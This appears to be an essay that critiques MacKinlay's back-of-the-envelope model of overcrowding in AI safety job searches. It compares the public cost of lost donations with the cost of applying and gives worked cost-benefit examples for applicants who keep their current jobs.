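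The field gains from another applicant like Alice as long as the expected improvement in hires exceeds the public good she gives up by searching. MacKinlay later revised the model and put this loss at about $18,000, mainly donations. He estimated that one more attempt at a job costs Alice only about $690, so she has reason to keep applying long after the field stops benefiting. In his heavy-tailed case, the best number of applicants for the field is about 11,600, but people keep joining until there are more than 178,000.

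These numbers aren't forecasts, since the larger pool is about 160 times the estimated size of the entire AI safety workforce in 2025. MacKinlay describes the analysis as a back-of-the-envelope model and says nobody has measured the distribution of talent that its results depend on. He also assumes that the number of jobs is fixed, that employers can see exactly how good everyone is, and that applicants know nothing about their own ability. Because the number of jobs is fixed in his model, each additional applicant means exactly one more failed search. If organizations expanded to hire good applicants, some of those searches would succeed without displacing anyone. If employers judged applicants poorly, a larger pool would improve hiring by less than he supposes.

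The two costs also measure different things. The $18,000 is the public good lost per year of searching, so a six-month search loses about $9,000. The $690 is the cost of a single application, which MacKinlay spreads over the years in a job so that he can compare it with the job's yearly benefit. For example, Alice's six-month search costs her $25,000. If she finds two suitable openings a month, each application costs about $2,100, or roughly $700 for each of three years in a job.

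MacKinlay compares that amount with the benefit of adding one more person to a whole year's competition for jobs. Alice brings that benefit once per search, not once per application. If we compare whole searches, a failed one costs her $25,000 and the public $9,000. Someone who counted only what she would add, and valued it as highly as her own money, would then give up searching sooner than would be best for the field. The enormous excess in the model seems to come from comparing the cost of one application with the benefit of adding a candidate.

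Too many people may still be searching, because few of them count only what they would add beyond the person who would otherwise get the place. Under an exponential distribution of talent with 20 applicants for each place, a successful applicant produces about four times as much as she adds. Someone who credits herself with everything she would produce could easily decide on a search that isn't worthwhile. MacKinlay points out that the organizations that encourage her also don't bear the burden if her search fails.

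Nearly all of the cost in the model comes from Alice's months without pay. If she keeps her job and applies in the evenings, she continues to earn and donate, and loses only a few hours if she is rejected. MacKinlay advises people to apply for a few roles before they leave their jobs, and suggests treating a failure to get a career-transition grant as a warning not to quit.

### An application from someone with a job

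Suppose A works in security at a bank, donates $10,000 a year, and sees an AI safety post that she thinks she has a 2% chance of getting. On the cautious estimate used above, she would add $23,000 a year over the runner-up. She would also stop donating, which leaves $13,000 a year, or $26,000 if she stays for two years. The application is therefore worth

0.02 × $26,000 = $520.

The form takes an hour and a half, and she has a 20% chance of reaching later stages that take another six hours. That is 1.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.7 hours on average, or $135 if she could otherwise do $50 of good an hour. The employer's staff spend five minutes on each form and two hours on anyone who reaches the later stages, so she would take up about 29 minutes of their time on average. At $200 an hour, that costs about $97. The total cost is $232, so she should apply. At these costs, she should apply as long as her chance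 of an offer is above about 0.9%. If the post would otherwise stay empty, and she would produce $500,000 a year in it, the application is worth $19,600.

Quitting a job to search is much harder to justify. If it cost A $25,000, as it does Alice, even a guaranteed offer worth $26,000 would barely cover it. She could instead keep her job and send 20 applications over a year, the number Michael and Akash suggest for someone actively looking. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, she would have a 33% chance of at least one offer. Together, the applications would be worth about $8,600 and cost about $4,600.

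The chances probably aren't independent, since a weakness that puts off one employer may put off the rest. If her chance of getting any offer at all is only 10%, the 20 applications are worth $2,600 and she shouldn't send them all. She could start with five, for a total of about $1,200, and send more only if some get past the form.
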